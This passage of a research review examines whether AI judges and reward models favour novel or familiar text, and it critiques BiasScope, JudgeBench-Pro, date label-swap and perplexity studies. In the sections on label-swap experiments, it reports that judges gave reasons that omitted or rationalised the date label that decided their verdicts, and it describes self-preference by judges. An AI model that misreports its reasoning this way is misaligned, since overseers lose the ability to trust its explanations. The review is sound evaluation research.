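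Length is a more serious problem. The researchers tested its effect on RewardBench with two judges, Llama and Mistral. The rewritten answers were about 31% longer than the originals, despite the instruction to keep the length steady. The error rate rose from 24.9% to 46.4% for Llama and from 34.7% to 54.7% for Mistral. When the researchers cut the rewritten answers to roughly the original length, the rates fell to 27.9% and 36.1%, which reduced the average increase over the originals from about 21 points to 2.2.

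Lai and colleagues conclude that length is not the main cause, because some of the rise remained after the answers were cut. They also point out that when they lengthened answers without adding any other bias and then cut them, the error rate ended up 2.5 points below the original. Cutting an answer short damages it, so the remaining 2.2 points understate the effect of the other biases. Even so, about nine-tenths of the original rise disappeared, partly because the answers were shorter and partly because their endings were missing. The experiment cannot separate these two effects, and it mixed many biases together, so it does not isolate the effect of novelty.

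The hardest problem to fix is that the teacher rewrites only the wrong answer, with instructions to make it clear, logical and persuasive as well as biased. The correct answer stays as it was. A rise in errors therefore shows that judges fall for wrong answers more often after a capable model has tried to make those answers persuasive, but it doesn't show which of the changes persuaded the judges.

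Suppose the teacher rewrites the wrong answers to seem more inventive, and the better prose alone raises the judge's error rate by 10 points. If the judge dislikes unusual answers, the added novelty might lower the error rate by 3 points. The net rise is 7 points, so BiasScope would record a novelty bias even though the judge is biased against novelty. To rule this out, the teacher could also write a version with the same polish but no added novelty, and the researchers could compare the judge's error rates on the two versions.

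Lai and colleagues argue that the biases are real because the stronger of two teachers found 19 in Llama-3.1-8B, while the weaker found 9. If the teacher's own flaws were causing the errors, they reason, the weaker teacher should have produced more false discoveries. But a stronger teacher also writes better, so we would expect the same result if the judges were responding to polish. Retraining judges on rewritten answers reduced their errors, but the training covered many biases at once, so it doesn't show the effect of novelty alone.

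It is also unclear how novel the rewritten answers could be, because the teacher had to leave the conclusion unchanged and most JudgeBench questions have one right answer. A rewrite of a wrong algebra solution, for example, could reach the same wrong number by an unusual method or describe an ordinary method in unusual terms. At most, then, the test covered unconventional methods and wording. It did not include new theories or surprising claims, where novelty bias would matter most.

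### JudgeBench-Pro

Lai and colleagues built JudgeBench-Pro, a harder version of JudgeBench. They rewrote the wrong answer in each of JudgeBench's 620 pairs ten times, using ten biases that BiasScope had found in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which produced 6,200 new pairs. They kept only the 1,341 pairs that another judge, Qwen3-32B, got wrong whichever answer came first. Four researchers then checked those pairs and removed 163 in which the two answers agreed, leaving 1,178.

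Five larger models did much worse on these pairs than on the original benchmark.

| Judge | Errors on JudgeBench | Errors on JudgeBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% |

The average rise was 25.9 points. The paper mistakenly gives this figure as the average error rate on JudgeBench-Pro, which was 53.2%. GPT-4o did much worse than random guessing.

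But these pairs are in the benchmark because a judge failed on them, and questions that one judge gets wrong tend to be hard for others too. Suppose two judges each get 35% of pairs wrong, but the second gets 60% wrong among those the first got wrong, because the same questions are hard for both. If we keep only those pairs, the second judge's error rate rises from 35% to 60% without any rewriting. Comparing error rates on the rewritten pairs with error rates on all of JudgeBench therefore mixes the effect of rewriting with the effect of choosing hard questions. A fair comparison would test each judge on the original versions of the same 1,178 pairs.

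For the same reason, the benchmark can't show how common any bias is. Qwen3-32B got 78% of the rewritten pairs right in at least one order, and the researchers discarded all of those. The human check doesn't solve this problem, because the annotators mainly compared the two answers in each pair. That can confirm that the rewritten answer is still wrong, but not why a judge preferred it. The researchers also report results by subject, not by bias, so there is no figure for novelty.

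An independent test confirms that the pairs are hard. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, ran seven judges on both benchmarks and averaged their accuracy on knowledge questions, on reasoning questions, and on choosing correctly in both answer orders. This average was lower on JudgeBench-Pro than on the original JudgeBench, by between 10.9 points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 47.0 points (Claude Haiku 4.5). On reasoning questions alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on JudgeBench-Pro. The judges' ranking for choosing correctly in both orders was identical on the two benchmarks. The test used the same selected pairs and did not repeat the search that produced the biases. Like the original test, it did not separate the results by bias.

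The same study shows how such selection can mislead. Li and colleagues built a set of 245 hard pairs by keeping those that at least one of their judges got wrong. On these, Claude Haiku 4.5 was 11.3 points better than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 at detecting that an answer had left out an important condition. They then built 139 hard pairs without looking at any judge's mistakes, and Haiku's advantage disappeared. The second comparison is imprecise because only 30 of those pairs tested for omissions, but it still shows that the first result wasn't safe to generalise.

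### Other automatic searches

Some newer benchmarks still test only fixed lists of biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12, including length, authority, flattery and position, and found that even strong judges remained highly susceptible to several. It did not test novelty, so it provides no evidence for or against novelty bias.

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) is the closest alternative to BiasScope and avoids several of its problems. It searched for biases in a reward model, which gives responses numerical scores that developers use to train other models. Wang and colleagues had a language model suggest features that might explain why some responses scored higher than others. They did not tell it that they were looking for biases, because it might then have repeated ones from its training data. BiasScope, by contrast, prompts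 its teacher model to judge whether a "cognitive bias" caused a mistake, and gives length bias as an example. Many of the names on its lists, such as confirmation bias and moral licensing, are standard terms in psychology, and the teacher may also have repeated "novelty bias" from its training data.

Wang and colleagues also used a stricter test. For each feature, a model rewrote a response once to add the feature and once to remove it, so both versions had been rewritten. A feature counted as a bias only if the reward model preferred the versions with it and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the versions without it. In the later stages they repeated this with rewriting models from three companies, in case one had a peculiar style. They required both preferences to be statistically significant after correcting for the number of features tested.

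Seventeen features survived this process and a manual check, but only ten held up when the researchers tested them again on new prompts with a stricter threshold. Many of BiasScope's candidates would probably fail a retest too, since they had passed a less demanding test, in which each only had to raise the error rate above its original level once.

None of the 17 features was a preference for novelty, but this is only slight evidence against such a preference, because the search covered one reward model and 20 topics. Wang and colleagues also set up the search to avoid features that would require major changes to a response. That allows features like triple spacing, but making an idea more original usually means changing the idea. Their results also show that a bias can depend on the subject, since the reward model strongly preferred lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mix of prompts.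 A preference for novelty might similarly appear in brainstorming and vanish in arithmetic, and an average over both would hide it.

Two other methods also go beyond naming mistakes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of responses, then checked them against altered versions of the text and reduced them to six suspected biases. *Auditing the Judge* looks for possible biases in cases where AI judges and people disagree, then alters the text in cases where they agreed and measures how far the AI's decisions shift. Starting from disagreements helps exclude preferences that human readers share, such as a reasonable taste for originality in a short story. Measuring the shift also gives the size of each bias, which the published evidence on novelty bias lacks.

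## Does labelling an answer as new change an AI judge's verdict?

Marking an answer as new has made AI judges more likely to choose it, even when its wording stayed the same. In experiments on models from 2024 and 2025, most judges' verdicts on factual explanations shifted by 13 to 37 percentage points, and one judge's verdicts on short stories shifted by 71. Indirect evidence suggests that the strongest current models resist irrelevant dates better. The experiments with labels don't show how judges treat ideas that really are new.

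### Swapping the labels

BiasScope rewrote whole answers, so it couldn't separate novelty from better prose. Experimenters can avoid this problem by changing only a label on the answer. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave a judge two answers to the same question and made up a date for each. They told the judge that one "was written recently (in 2025)" and the other "was written a long time ago (in 1950)", then swapped the dates and asked again.

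The verdict shift rate is how often the first answer wins when it is labelled new, minus how often it wins when it is labelled old. Suppose a judge compares ten pairs, and the first answer wins seven times when labelled new and four times when labelled old. The shift is 30 percentage points. A judge that ignores the labels has a shift of zero. So does a judge that always picks the first answer, because that answer wins all ten times under either label.

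In this example, the answer labelled new won seven times in the first round and six in the second, or 65% of the time. Subtracting one half from that win rate gives a novelty bias of 15 points, which is half the verdict shift rate. The verdict shift rate is a net figure, although the paper describes it as the share of verdicts that flip. If four verdicts move towards the new label and one moves away, five have flipped but only three are counted in the rate.

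Marioriyad and colleagues took 100 pairs each from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations from Reddit, and LitBench, a collection of short stories. The judges were GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which newer models have since surpassed.

| Judge | Material | First answer wins when "new" | First answer wins when "old" | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Explanations | 72% | 42% | 30 |
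| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Explanations | 58% | 42% | 16 |
| GPT-4o | Stories | 77% | 61% | 16 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Stories | 77% | 73% | 4 |

The date influenced GPT-4o more than a claim of expertise did. Swapping the labels that attributed one explanation to an expert and the other to an unknown source shifted its verdicts by 18 points.

The paper gives no margins of error, but we can estimate how large a shift must be to be statistically significant with 100 pairs. If the labels had no effect, each changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way. Five changes would all go the same way one time in 16, and six would do so one time in 32, so 6 points is the smallest shift that could pass the usual 5% threshold. The shift must be larger when more verdicts change. If 20 change, they must split at least 15 to 5, a shift of 10 points, and if 40 change, they must split at least 27 to 13,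 a shift of 14. With 20 changes, an experiment with 100 pairs would detect a true shift of about 12 points four times in five.

GPT-4o's 30-point shift on explanations is therefore far too large to be due to chance. The two 16-point shifts are also too large, unless nearly 60 of the 100 verdicts changed. Gemini's 4-point shift on stories could easily be due to chance.

### Six judges and the reasons they gave

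A larger study, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), repeated the test with six judges, again on 100 pairs of each kind, and also counted how often a judge's written reason mentioned the date. The table shows five of the judges. The sixth, Claude-3-Haiku, never mentioned the date and had the largest shift on stories, at 71 points.

| Judge | Shift on explanations | Reasons mentioning the date | Shift on stories | Reasons mentioning the date |
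|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama3-70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

GPT-4o's shifts are identical to those in the first study, so they add no independent evidence. The other judges' results do add evidence, and all of those judges shifted towards the new label. The study also swapped labels for the author's gender, which shifted verdicts by between −6 and +4 points with no consistent direction. This suggests how large a shift can appear in an experiment of this size when a label has no real effect. Most of the date shifts are several times larger.

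Reading the judges' written reasons would not have revealed the bias. A 30-point shift means that the date decided at least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 verdicts on explanations, so accurate reasons would have mentioned the date about 30% of the time. GPT-4o's reasons never did. In the first study, neither judge's reasons mentioned any label, and both judges cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it asked for a brief reason and told judges to consider correctness and clarity.

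Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the date when they judged explanations, but their verdicts shifted about as much as those of the judges that didn't mention it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) also found that judges of summaries frequently rationalised their verdicts when researchers manipulated the labels.

### Dates in search results

Dates may also affect which sources people see. Some search systems fetch about 100 passages with a fast method, then use a language model to rerank them by relevance. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models as rerankers: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, and two sizes each of LLaMA3 and Qwen2.5. After a model had ranked 100 passages, the researchers added invented publication dates and had it rank them again. They dated the top passage 1926 and each following passage one year later, so the last was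 dated 2025.

Passages moved an average of 1.8 ranks for GPT-4o and up to 5.3 for LLaMA3-8B, and one passage moved 95 ranks. The average date in the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years more recent. Completely reversing the list would have made it 90 years more recent, so the models still relied mostly on the passages themselves. Replacing the tenth passage with the one ranked 58th would be enough to make the average date 4.8 years more recent.

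Fang and colleagues conclude that all seven models favour recent content, but this part of the experiment can't establish that. The top ten passages started with the ten oldest dates, so any passage that moved into the top ten had a newer date than those it joined. Even random reshuffling would make the top of the list newer and the bottom older, which is the pattern they found. To measure the effect of the dates, they would have needed to also rerank the same lists without dates, or with the same date on every passage.

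In their second, more informative experiment, four of the models chose between pairs of passages that human assessors had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated the model's preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again. On average, Qwen2.5-72B reversed 9% of its choices, Qwen2.5-7B 12%, LLaMA3-70B 21% and LLaMA3-8B 25%.

These rates probably overstate the effect of recency. The old date always went to the passage the model had just preferred, so a reversal for any other reason also counted as recency bias. Adding almost any note can change some verdicts. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) studied eight models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. When told that the assistant behind one answer was a software engineer, a typical model changed about 4 more verdicts in 100 than it did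 when the researchers simply repeated the prompt. If date labels disturb verdicts about as much, recency still accounts for most of LLaMA's reversals, but perhaps only about half of Qwen2.5-72B's. This problem affects the label swap less because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

### Do newer judges still respond to labels?

The closest test of the newest models has them answer questions rather than judge answers. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) gave models an older and a newer version of a Wikipedia page and asked about a date when the newer version applied. Each version was labelled with its true revision date and a supposed download date, which was irrelevant to the question. When the researchers swapped the download dates, the accuracy of five open-weight models fell by 38 to 51 points. Telling the models to ignore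 the download dates made little difference.

Results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 changed by at most 2.3 points. Both also did well on invented records, where they couldn't have remembered the answers. When set to reason at length, both answered every question correctly before and after the versions' download dates were swapped, while the same swap lowered the open-weight models' scores by more than 90 points.

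However, the open-weight models favoured the version with the earlier download date in the main test. The two dates were the day of the question and the day after. A model can therefore be very sensitive to dates without preferring the newest one.

Lukassen and colleagues compared judges from 2024 and 2026 on other labels. None of the five text-writing judges from 2026 was clearly biased by a famous model's name on an answer or by a claim that most people preferred it, though the instructions told them to ignore the names. Such biases can return when developers adapt a model for cheaper judging. Not counting changes that repetition alone produced, the claim that most people preferred an answer changed 6 in 100 verdicts for Qwen3.8-27B, but 26 and 27 in 100 for two decision models built on it.

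Recent AI judges can also follow a label over the evidence. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four judges to check answers that cited internet standards, some of which newer standards had replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents. From these alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations, but it caught only one when a record wrongly listed the outdated documents as still in force. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and Gemma 4 from 13 to none. The judges passed most of the missed answers without comment.

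These newer studies don't repeat the swap between 1950 and 2025, so we don't know how large that shift would be for a current judge. An average shift might also hide effects that vary between texts. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) gave judges identical documents under different filenames and found a small consistent bias and another of similar size that depended on the document.

### When a date is evidence

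A judge may have good reason to prefer the answer dated 2025. If the question is which treatment doctors recommend for an illness, an answer from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, and a judge that can't check every detail should take that into account. The dates in these experiments are false, but the judge isn't told that.

This argument can justify a large shift in verdicts even when the date is weak evidence, because the judge has to choose one answer. Suppose the content of two explanations gives the judge no reason to prefer either, and the date makes the newer one 55% likely to be better. The judge should then choose the newer one every time. If 30 of 100 pairs are like this, swapping the labels will change all 30 verdicts.

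Dates can help when they are accurate. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested a rule that favoured recent documents in cases where outdated ones might override a model's correct answer. With accurate dates on the current documents, the rule cut such errors from 16 in 66 to none for GPT-4o and from 27 in 77 to none for Claude. When the dates were wrong, a reranker that used them never selected the current document.

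The argument could therefore explain some of the shift on explanations, and it fits the finding that five of the six judges shifted less on stories. But neither label-swap study separated explanations of changing subjects from explanations of settled ones, such as why the Earth has seasons. The argument also can't easily explain the results on fiction. A story doesn't become incorrect with age, and the judge can read the whole text, yet the date shifted Gemma's verdicts by 31 points and Claude-3-Haiku's by 71. A judge might assume that modern readers prefer modern stories, but those readers would see the same words under either label.

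Sometimes the older source is the right one. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested models on German legal questions, including one about a police officer who ordered a blood test in March 2017 without asking an available judge. The order was unlawful at the time, but a change in the law in August 2017 would have allowed it. Models that could search the web showed a marked tendency to apply the newer law to such cases. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, also report a default preference for newer law on a benchmark of 51,956 Chinese civil judgments.

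Shah and colleagues ran a control that distinguishes sensible use of dates from a bias against old documents. They kept an answer and its citation the same, but moved the date in the question to before the newer standard existed, which made the old citation correct. Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly called 3 of 48 such citations invalid, and the other three judges called none invalid. In an earlier pilot, a different open model, Qwen 2.5 32B, objected to almost every old citation whatever the date. The four newer judges were evidently comparing dates, at least when the question made clear that dates mattered.

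A similar control could settle the question for the label swap. Researchers could swap the dates on three sets of answers: one about changing subjects, one about settled subjects, and one about past events governed by rules that have since changed. A judge that treats dates as evidence should favour the newer date in the first set, ignore the dates in the second, and favour the date from the right period in the third. A judge with a novelty bias would favour the newer date in all three.

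The researchers should also include pairs in which both answers have the same date, to measure how many verdicts change when any date is added. They should try smaller gaps too, such as 2023 against 2025, because the judges may have been avoiding the 1950 label for being so old rather than favouring the new one.

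## Do AI judges prefer unfamiliar text or familiar text?

Studies that measure the text itself, instead of attaching a label to it, have mostly found that AI judges give higher marks to predictable writing. This is familiarity bias, which appears in BiasScope's lists as often as novelty bias. But predictable writing is often better, and few of these studies held quality fixed. The most detailed study followed two families of small models through their training and didn't establish a preference in either direction. One judge in that study usually chose scrambled words over a story when asked which was more creative.

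### Predictable summaries and chat replies

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) compared GPT-4's marks with experts' marks on four qualities of news summaries, using 16 summaries of each of 100 articles. The researchers grouped the summaries by mark and used GPT-3 to calculate each group's average perplexity.

| Quality | GPT-4's 2s | GPT-4's 5s | Experts' 2s | Experts' 5s |
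|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 8.15 | 5.34 | 6.80 | 6.36 |
| Consistency with the article | 7.61 | 6.06 | 7.42 | 6.43 |
| Fluency | 7.45 | 6.01 | 7.71 | 6.39 |
| Relevance | 7.53 | 5.51 | 7.14 | 6.26 |

The experts also gave higher scores to more predictable summaries, so part of GPT-4's preference may be justified. For fluency, the drop in perplexity from summaries scored 2 to those scored 5 was about the same for GPT-4 and the experts. For coherence, the drop was more than six times as large for GPT-4 as for the experts.

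These averages depend on how freely each judge gives each mark. If GPT-4 reserved its 5s for a few outstanding summaries, those summaries could be unusually predictable even if predictability affected its marks no more than the experts'. GPT-4 did mark consistency much more harshly than the experts. However, it also gave higher coherence marks to summaries of more predictable articles. The articles had an average perplexity of 8.32 where GPT-4 gave a 2 and 6.51 where it gave a 5, compared with 7.67 and 7.63 for the experts. This suggests that the familiarity of the material influenced GPT-4's marks in a way that had little to do with the quality of the summaries.

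Familiarity might also explain why some judges favour their own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) studied conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies. GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time when they preferred its own reply, but only 42% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

Wataoka and colleagues compared how people and six open models responded to differences in perplexity. Four of the six favoured the more predictable reply more strongly than people did, and whether they had written the reply themselves made little difference. Several Llama models showed this stronger preference. The researchers conclude that judges prefer their own replies because they find them familiar.

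That explanation is incomplete. The researchers didn't test it on GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, because they couldn't obtain its perplexities. It also doesn't fit oasst-pythia-12b, one of the four open models. That model's own replies were more predictable to it than other models' replies, and it favoured predictable replies more than people did, yet it slightly underrated its own.

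Self-preference also occurs where style shouldn't matter. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports an experiment in which 12 models judged whether programs would pass particular tests. The researchers knew the right answers from running the programs. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to judge wrongly that it would pass if GPT-5 had written it as if an unrelated model had. These mistakes were rare, since GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time overall.

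A model that misunderstands a problem when it writes a program may misunderstand it in the same way when it judges the program. This would explain self-preference more simply than familiarity does, though familiar-looking code might also contribute. Self-preference is therefore weak evidence of familiarity bias unless the researchers also measure familiarity.

AI judges can also favor familiar content. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) describes a "familiar knowledge bias", in which a judge prefers a reply that repeats a well-known idiom or fact to one that does what the user asked. For example, if a user asks for a new ending to "the early bird catches the worm", the judge might prefer a reply that repeats the original proverb.

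Their test has 12 such pairs, each shown in both orders. GPT-4o chose correctly 23 times out of 24, GPT-3.5 11 times, and AutoJ, a model trained specifically to judge, 5 times. A judge that always picked the first reply would score 12, so GPT-3.5's result doesn't show a preference. AutoJ's result suggests one, but Park and colleagues drew many of their examples from mistakes by a group of judges that included AutoJ. The test therefore shows that the error occurs, but not how common it is.

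### One number for both biases

A single coefficient can express both familiarity bias and novelty bias. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, introduced it to describe "typicality bias", a tendency of human raters to prefer conventional text. They model the reward that a reply y to a prompt x receives as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π(y | x) + ε(x)

r_true is the reply's real quality, π(y | x) is the probability that a base model gives the reply, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. A base model has been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. If α is positive, raters reward predictability beyond real quality, which is familiarity bias, and if it is negative, they reward unpredictability, which is novelty bias in the sense of statistical surprise.

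To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of replies that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, and tested whether the more predictable reply in each pair tended to be rated more helpful. They measured predictability as the average log-probability per token, which is the surprise score with its sign reversed. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07.

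Suppose two equally correct replies have surprise scores of 1.5 and 2.0. If α is 0.57, the odds that raters find the more predictable reply more helpful are e^(0.57 × 0.5), or 1.33 to 1, which is a 57% chance. If α were −0.57, the chance would be 43%.

Replies matched on correctness can still differ in quality. A more predictable reply may also be clearer or more complete, which are good reasons to find it more helpful. The matched-pair analysis did not control for these qualities or for length, so α includes their effects to the extent that they correlate with predictability. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness statistically, they got slightly lower estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

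These estimates describe people, but *Verbalized Sampling* also covers a dataset in which GPT-4 chose the reply it judged better in each pair. Five base models assigned higher probability to GPT-4's choice in about 58% to 60% of pairs. This is consistent with familiarity bias, but the comparison didn't hold correctness or any other quality fixed, so it doesn't provide an α for GPT-4.

A rater's bias, measured by the coefficient α, can also affect a model trained on the ratings. In a common form of this training, developers reward the model for high ratings and penalise it, with weight β, for moving away from its starting point. If the starting point is the base model, the model that best meets this objective gives each reply a probability proportional to π(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true / β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

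Suppose a base model chooses between two equally good jokes and tells one of them 60% of the time. If α equals β, then γ is 2 and the trained model will tell that joke 69% of the time. If α is minus half of β, then γ is 0.5 and the trained model will tell it 55% of the time. A preference for the familiar therefore narrows what the model writes, while a mild preference for the novel broadens it. Other parts of training also affect variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and dataset, so we can't infer the raters' α from a model's output alone.

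### Stories and pictures

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, found that judges preferred predictable writing even when the task was creative. They collected 100 stories by people on Reddit and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A Llama 3.3 judge and 115 people then rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without knowing who had written them.

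People rated human-written and AI-written stories about equally for novelty, with averages of 3.03 and 3.18. The AI judge's averages were 4.20 and 4.90, and it gave every AI story full marks for originality. It also tended to give higher marks for novelty and originality to stories with lower perplexity, meaning more predictable wording.

Part of this pattern comes from pooling the AI and human stories. Among the AI stories alone, perplexity correlated positively but very weakly with the judge's marks, while among the human stories it correlated negatively. The judge may have preferred the polished style of AI prose, which happens to be predictable.

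The human raters may also have missed differences in style that were visible to the AI judge, because most were native Italian speakers and could read the stories in AI translations. Even so, the study's finding that AI judges and people assess creative writing differently agrees with *Art or Artifice?* (2023), which concluded that language models couldn't judge the creativity of stories as experts do.

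Judges of images face a similar problem when the correct picture is unusual. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tests whether judges prefer typical members of a category. One prompt calls for a pondside animal with a single small branch behind it. The correct picture shows a cockroach and one branch, and the wrong one shows a cat and gets the branch wrong. A judge passes only if it gives the correct picture a strictly higher score.

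People chose the correct picture in 82% to 91% of pairs, depending on whether the pictures showed animals, people or objects. GPT-5 passed in only 51% to 56%. This isn't clear evidence that GPT-5 prefers typical pictures, because a judge that couldn't count the branches would also pass about half the time. A judge that often gave both pictures the same score would pass less often, because ties count as failures.

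CLIPScore, an older automatic measure of how well a picture matches a text, passed in only 25% to 32% of pairs. Its scores are finely graded, so few of the failures can have been ties, and it must usually have scored the typical but wrong picture higher. The test is therefore stronger evidence of familiarity bias in some automatic measures than in GPT-5.

### Does training teach judges to prefer predictable stories?

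Training a base model to be an assistant tends to make its writing more conventional. If this training also made the model prefer conventional writing, then as a judge it would reward other models for becoming more conventional too. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this by comparing versions of the same models saved at different stages of training.

They used two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, with about 7 billion parameters per model. In both families, a base model goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it imitates example answers, and then direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of answers ranked by preference. Zephyr ends with DPO, while OLMo-2 has a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

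Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, and the writing became more predictable after training. Measured with a base model from the other family, the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than the OLMo-2 base model's. For Zephyr, the drop was 24% to 25%.

Each version then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Base models can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers had each judge complete a sentence about which response was better, or more creative, and recorded the probability it gave to "A" and to "B". They showed each pair in both orders, averaged the results, and fitted this equation:

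p = a + b × (difference in surprise score) + c × (difference in log length)

Here p is the probability of choosing the first of two stories, and each difference is the first story's value minus the second's. With length held fixed, a negative b means the judge prefers the more predictable story, and a positive b means it prefers the more surprising one. The sign of α has the opposite meaning.

| Judge | b for "better" (95% interval) | b for "more creative" (95% interval) |
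|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | −0.057 (−0.12 to −0.01) | −0.096 (−0.18 to −0.02) |
| OLMo-2 SFT | −0.048 (−0.11 to 0.01) | −0.058 (−0.16 to 0.03) |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −0.064 (−0.16 to 0.03) | −0.051 (−0.19 to 0.07) |
| OLMo-2 final | −0.069 (−0.18 to 0.03) | −0.054 (−0.21 to 0.08) |
| Zephyr base | 0.024 (−0.01 to 0.06) | 0.040 (−0.01 to 0.10) |
| Zephyr SFT | 0.023 (−0.02 to 0.08) | 0.052 (0.00 to 0.11) |
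| Zephyr DPO | 0.076 (−0.03 to 0.20) | 0.120 (0.03 to 0.24) |

The two families lean in opposite directions, the preferences are small, and most of the intervals include zero. For OLMo-2's judges, the stories in a typical pair differed in surprise score by 0.40, so a slope of −0.057 means the base judge favours the more predictable story by about 2 percentage points. Zephyr's DPO judge has the largest slope in the table, 0.120, and favours the more surprising story by about 4 points. That slope fell to 0.029 when the researchers measured surprise with the base model of the judge's own family instead.

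They also estimated how much training could have increased the preference for predictable stories without the experiment detecting it. For the judge with the highest upper bound, that bound was 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differed most in predictability. These bounds may be too low because the experiment used only ten prompts. They also cover only shifts towards predictable stories, so they don't rule out a larger shift towards surprising ones.

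A more basic problem is that every pair combined stories from two stages of training. Trained models write more predictably, so a judge that seems to prefer predictable stories may just prefer stories from better-trained models. Adjusting for the difference in stage changed the trained OLMo-2 judges' slopes for "more creative" from about −0.05 to between 0.03 and 0.08. All of these intervals still included zero, so the study doesn't establish whether any of the judges prefers familiar or surprising text. It shows only that the judges' preference for predictability changed little compared with their writing.

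To remove this problem, the researchers tried to get one model to write equally good stories that differed only in predictability. Asking the model for an improbable story didn't make its stories less predictable. Making its word choice more random did, but it also made the stories less coherent. In the four pairs the researchers read without knowing which story was which, the more random stories scored 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5, and all four ordinary ones scored 5. The researchers also tried selecting the least predictable of the model's ordinary stories, but some of these contradicted themselves.

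The researchers abandoned the experiment before showing these pairs to a judge. They found predictability and coherence hard to separate in their readings, so some of the familiarity bias in other studies could be a reasonable preference for coherent text.

### A taste for novelty, or a failure to judge?

Before measuring preferences, Nik Khah and Bahreini checked whether each judge could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. They gave each judge 60 such pairs and asked which text was better. Every judge chose the real story at least 88% of the time.

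When asked which text was more creative, the two base models still chose the real story 95% and 88% of the time, but all five trained judges failed the check. The three trained OLMo-2 judges chose the real story in 47% or 48% of pairs, mostly because they answered "A" whichever text came first, so their results reflect a failure to do the task rather than a preference for novelty.

Zephyr's SFT judge, by contrast, chose the scrambled text 87% of the time (about 52 out of 60), which would happen by chance less than once in a million tries. It could tell the two texts apart, since it chose the real story 88% of the time when asked which was better. The researchers suggest that it treats "creative" as meaning "unusual", whether or not the text is good.

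If that is right, this is an extreme form of novelty bias on a question about creativity, because the judge lets unusualness outweigh a total loss of meaning. But the result doesn't measure novelty bias as defined earlier, which compares items of equal quality, or show how the judge treats unusual stories that make sense. Zephyr's DPO judge had a slope more than twice as large on real stories, yet it chose scrambled text only 60% of the time.

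Changing the question again would test the researchers' explanation. A judge that treats "creative" as "unusual" should choose the scrambled text when asked which is more unusual and the real story when asked which is more conventional. If it chose the scrambled text both times, novelty would not explain its preference.

The check is also easy to pass. Even when asked which story was better, the judges preferred one that fitted the prompt to one written for a different prompt only 50% to 70% of the time. They could recognise English prose but often overlooked whether it answered the request.

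### Why the studies point in different directions

The evidence that judges prefer familiar text is mainly about predictable wording, so it doesn't contradict the finding that judges favour answers labelled new. The same judge could prefer a conventional explanation of the seasons to an eccentric one, and also prefer the conventional explanation when it is dated 2025 instead of 1950. These studies also don't show how judges treat original ideas, because none of them compared ideas that experts considered equally good but not equally original.

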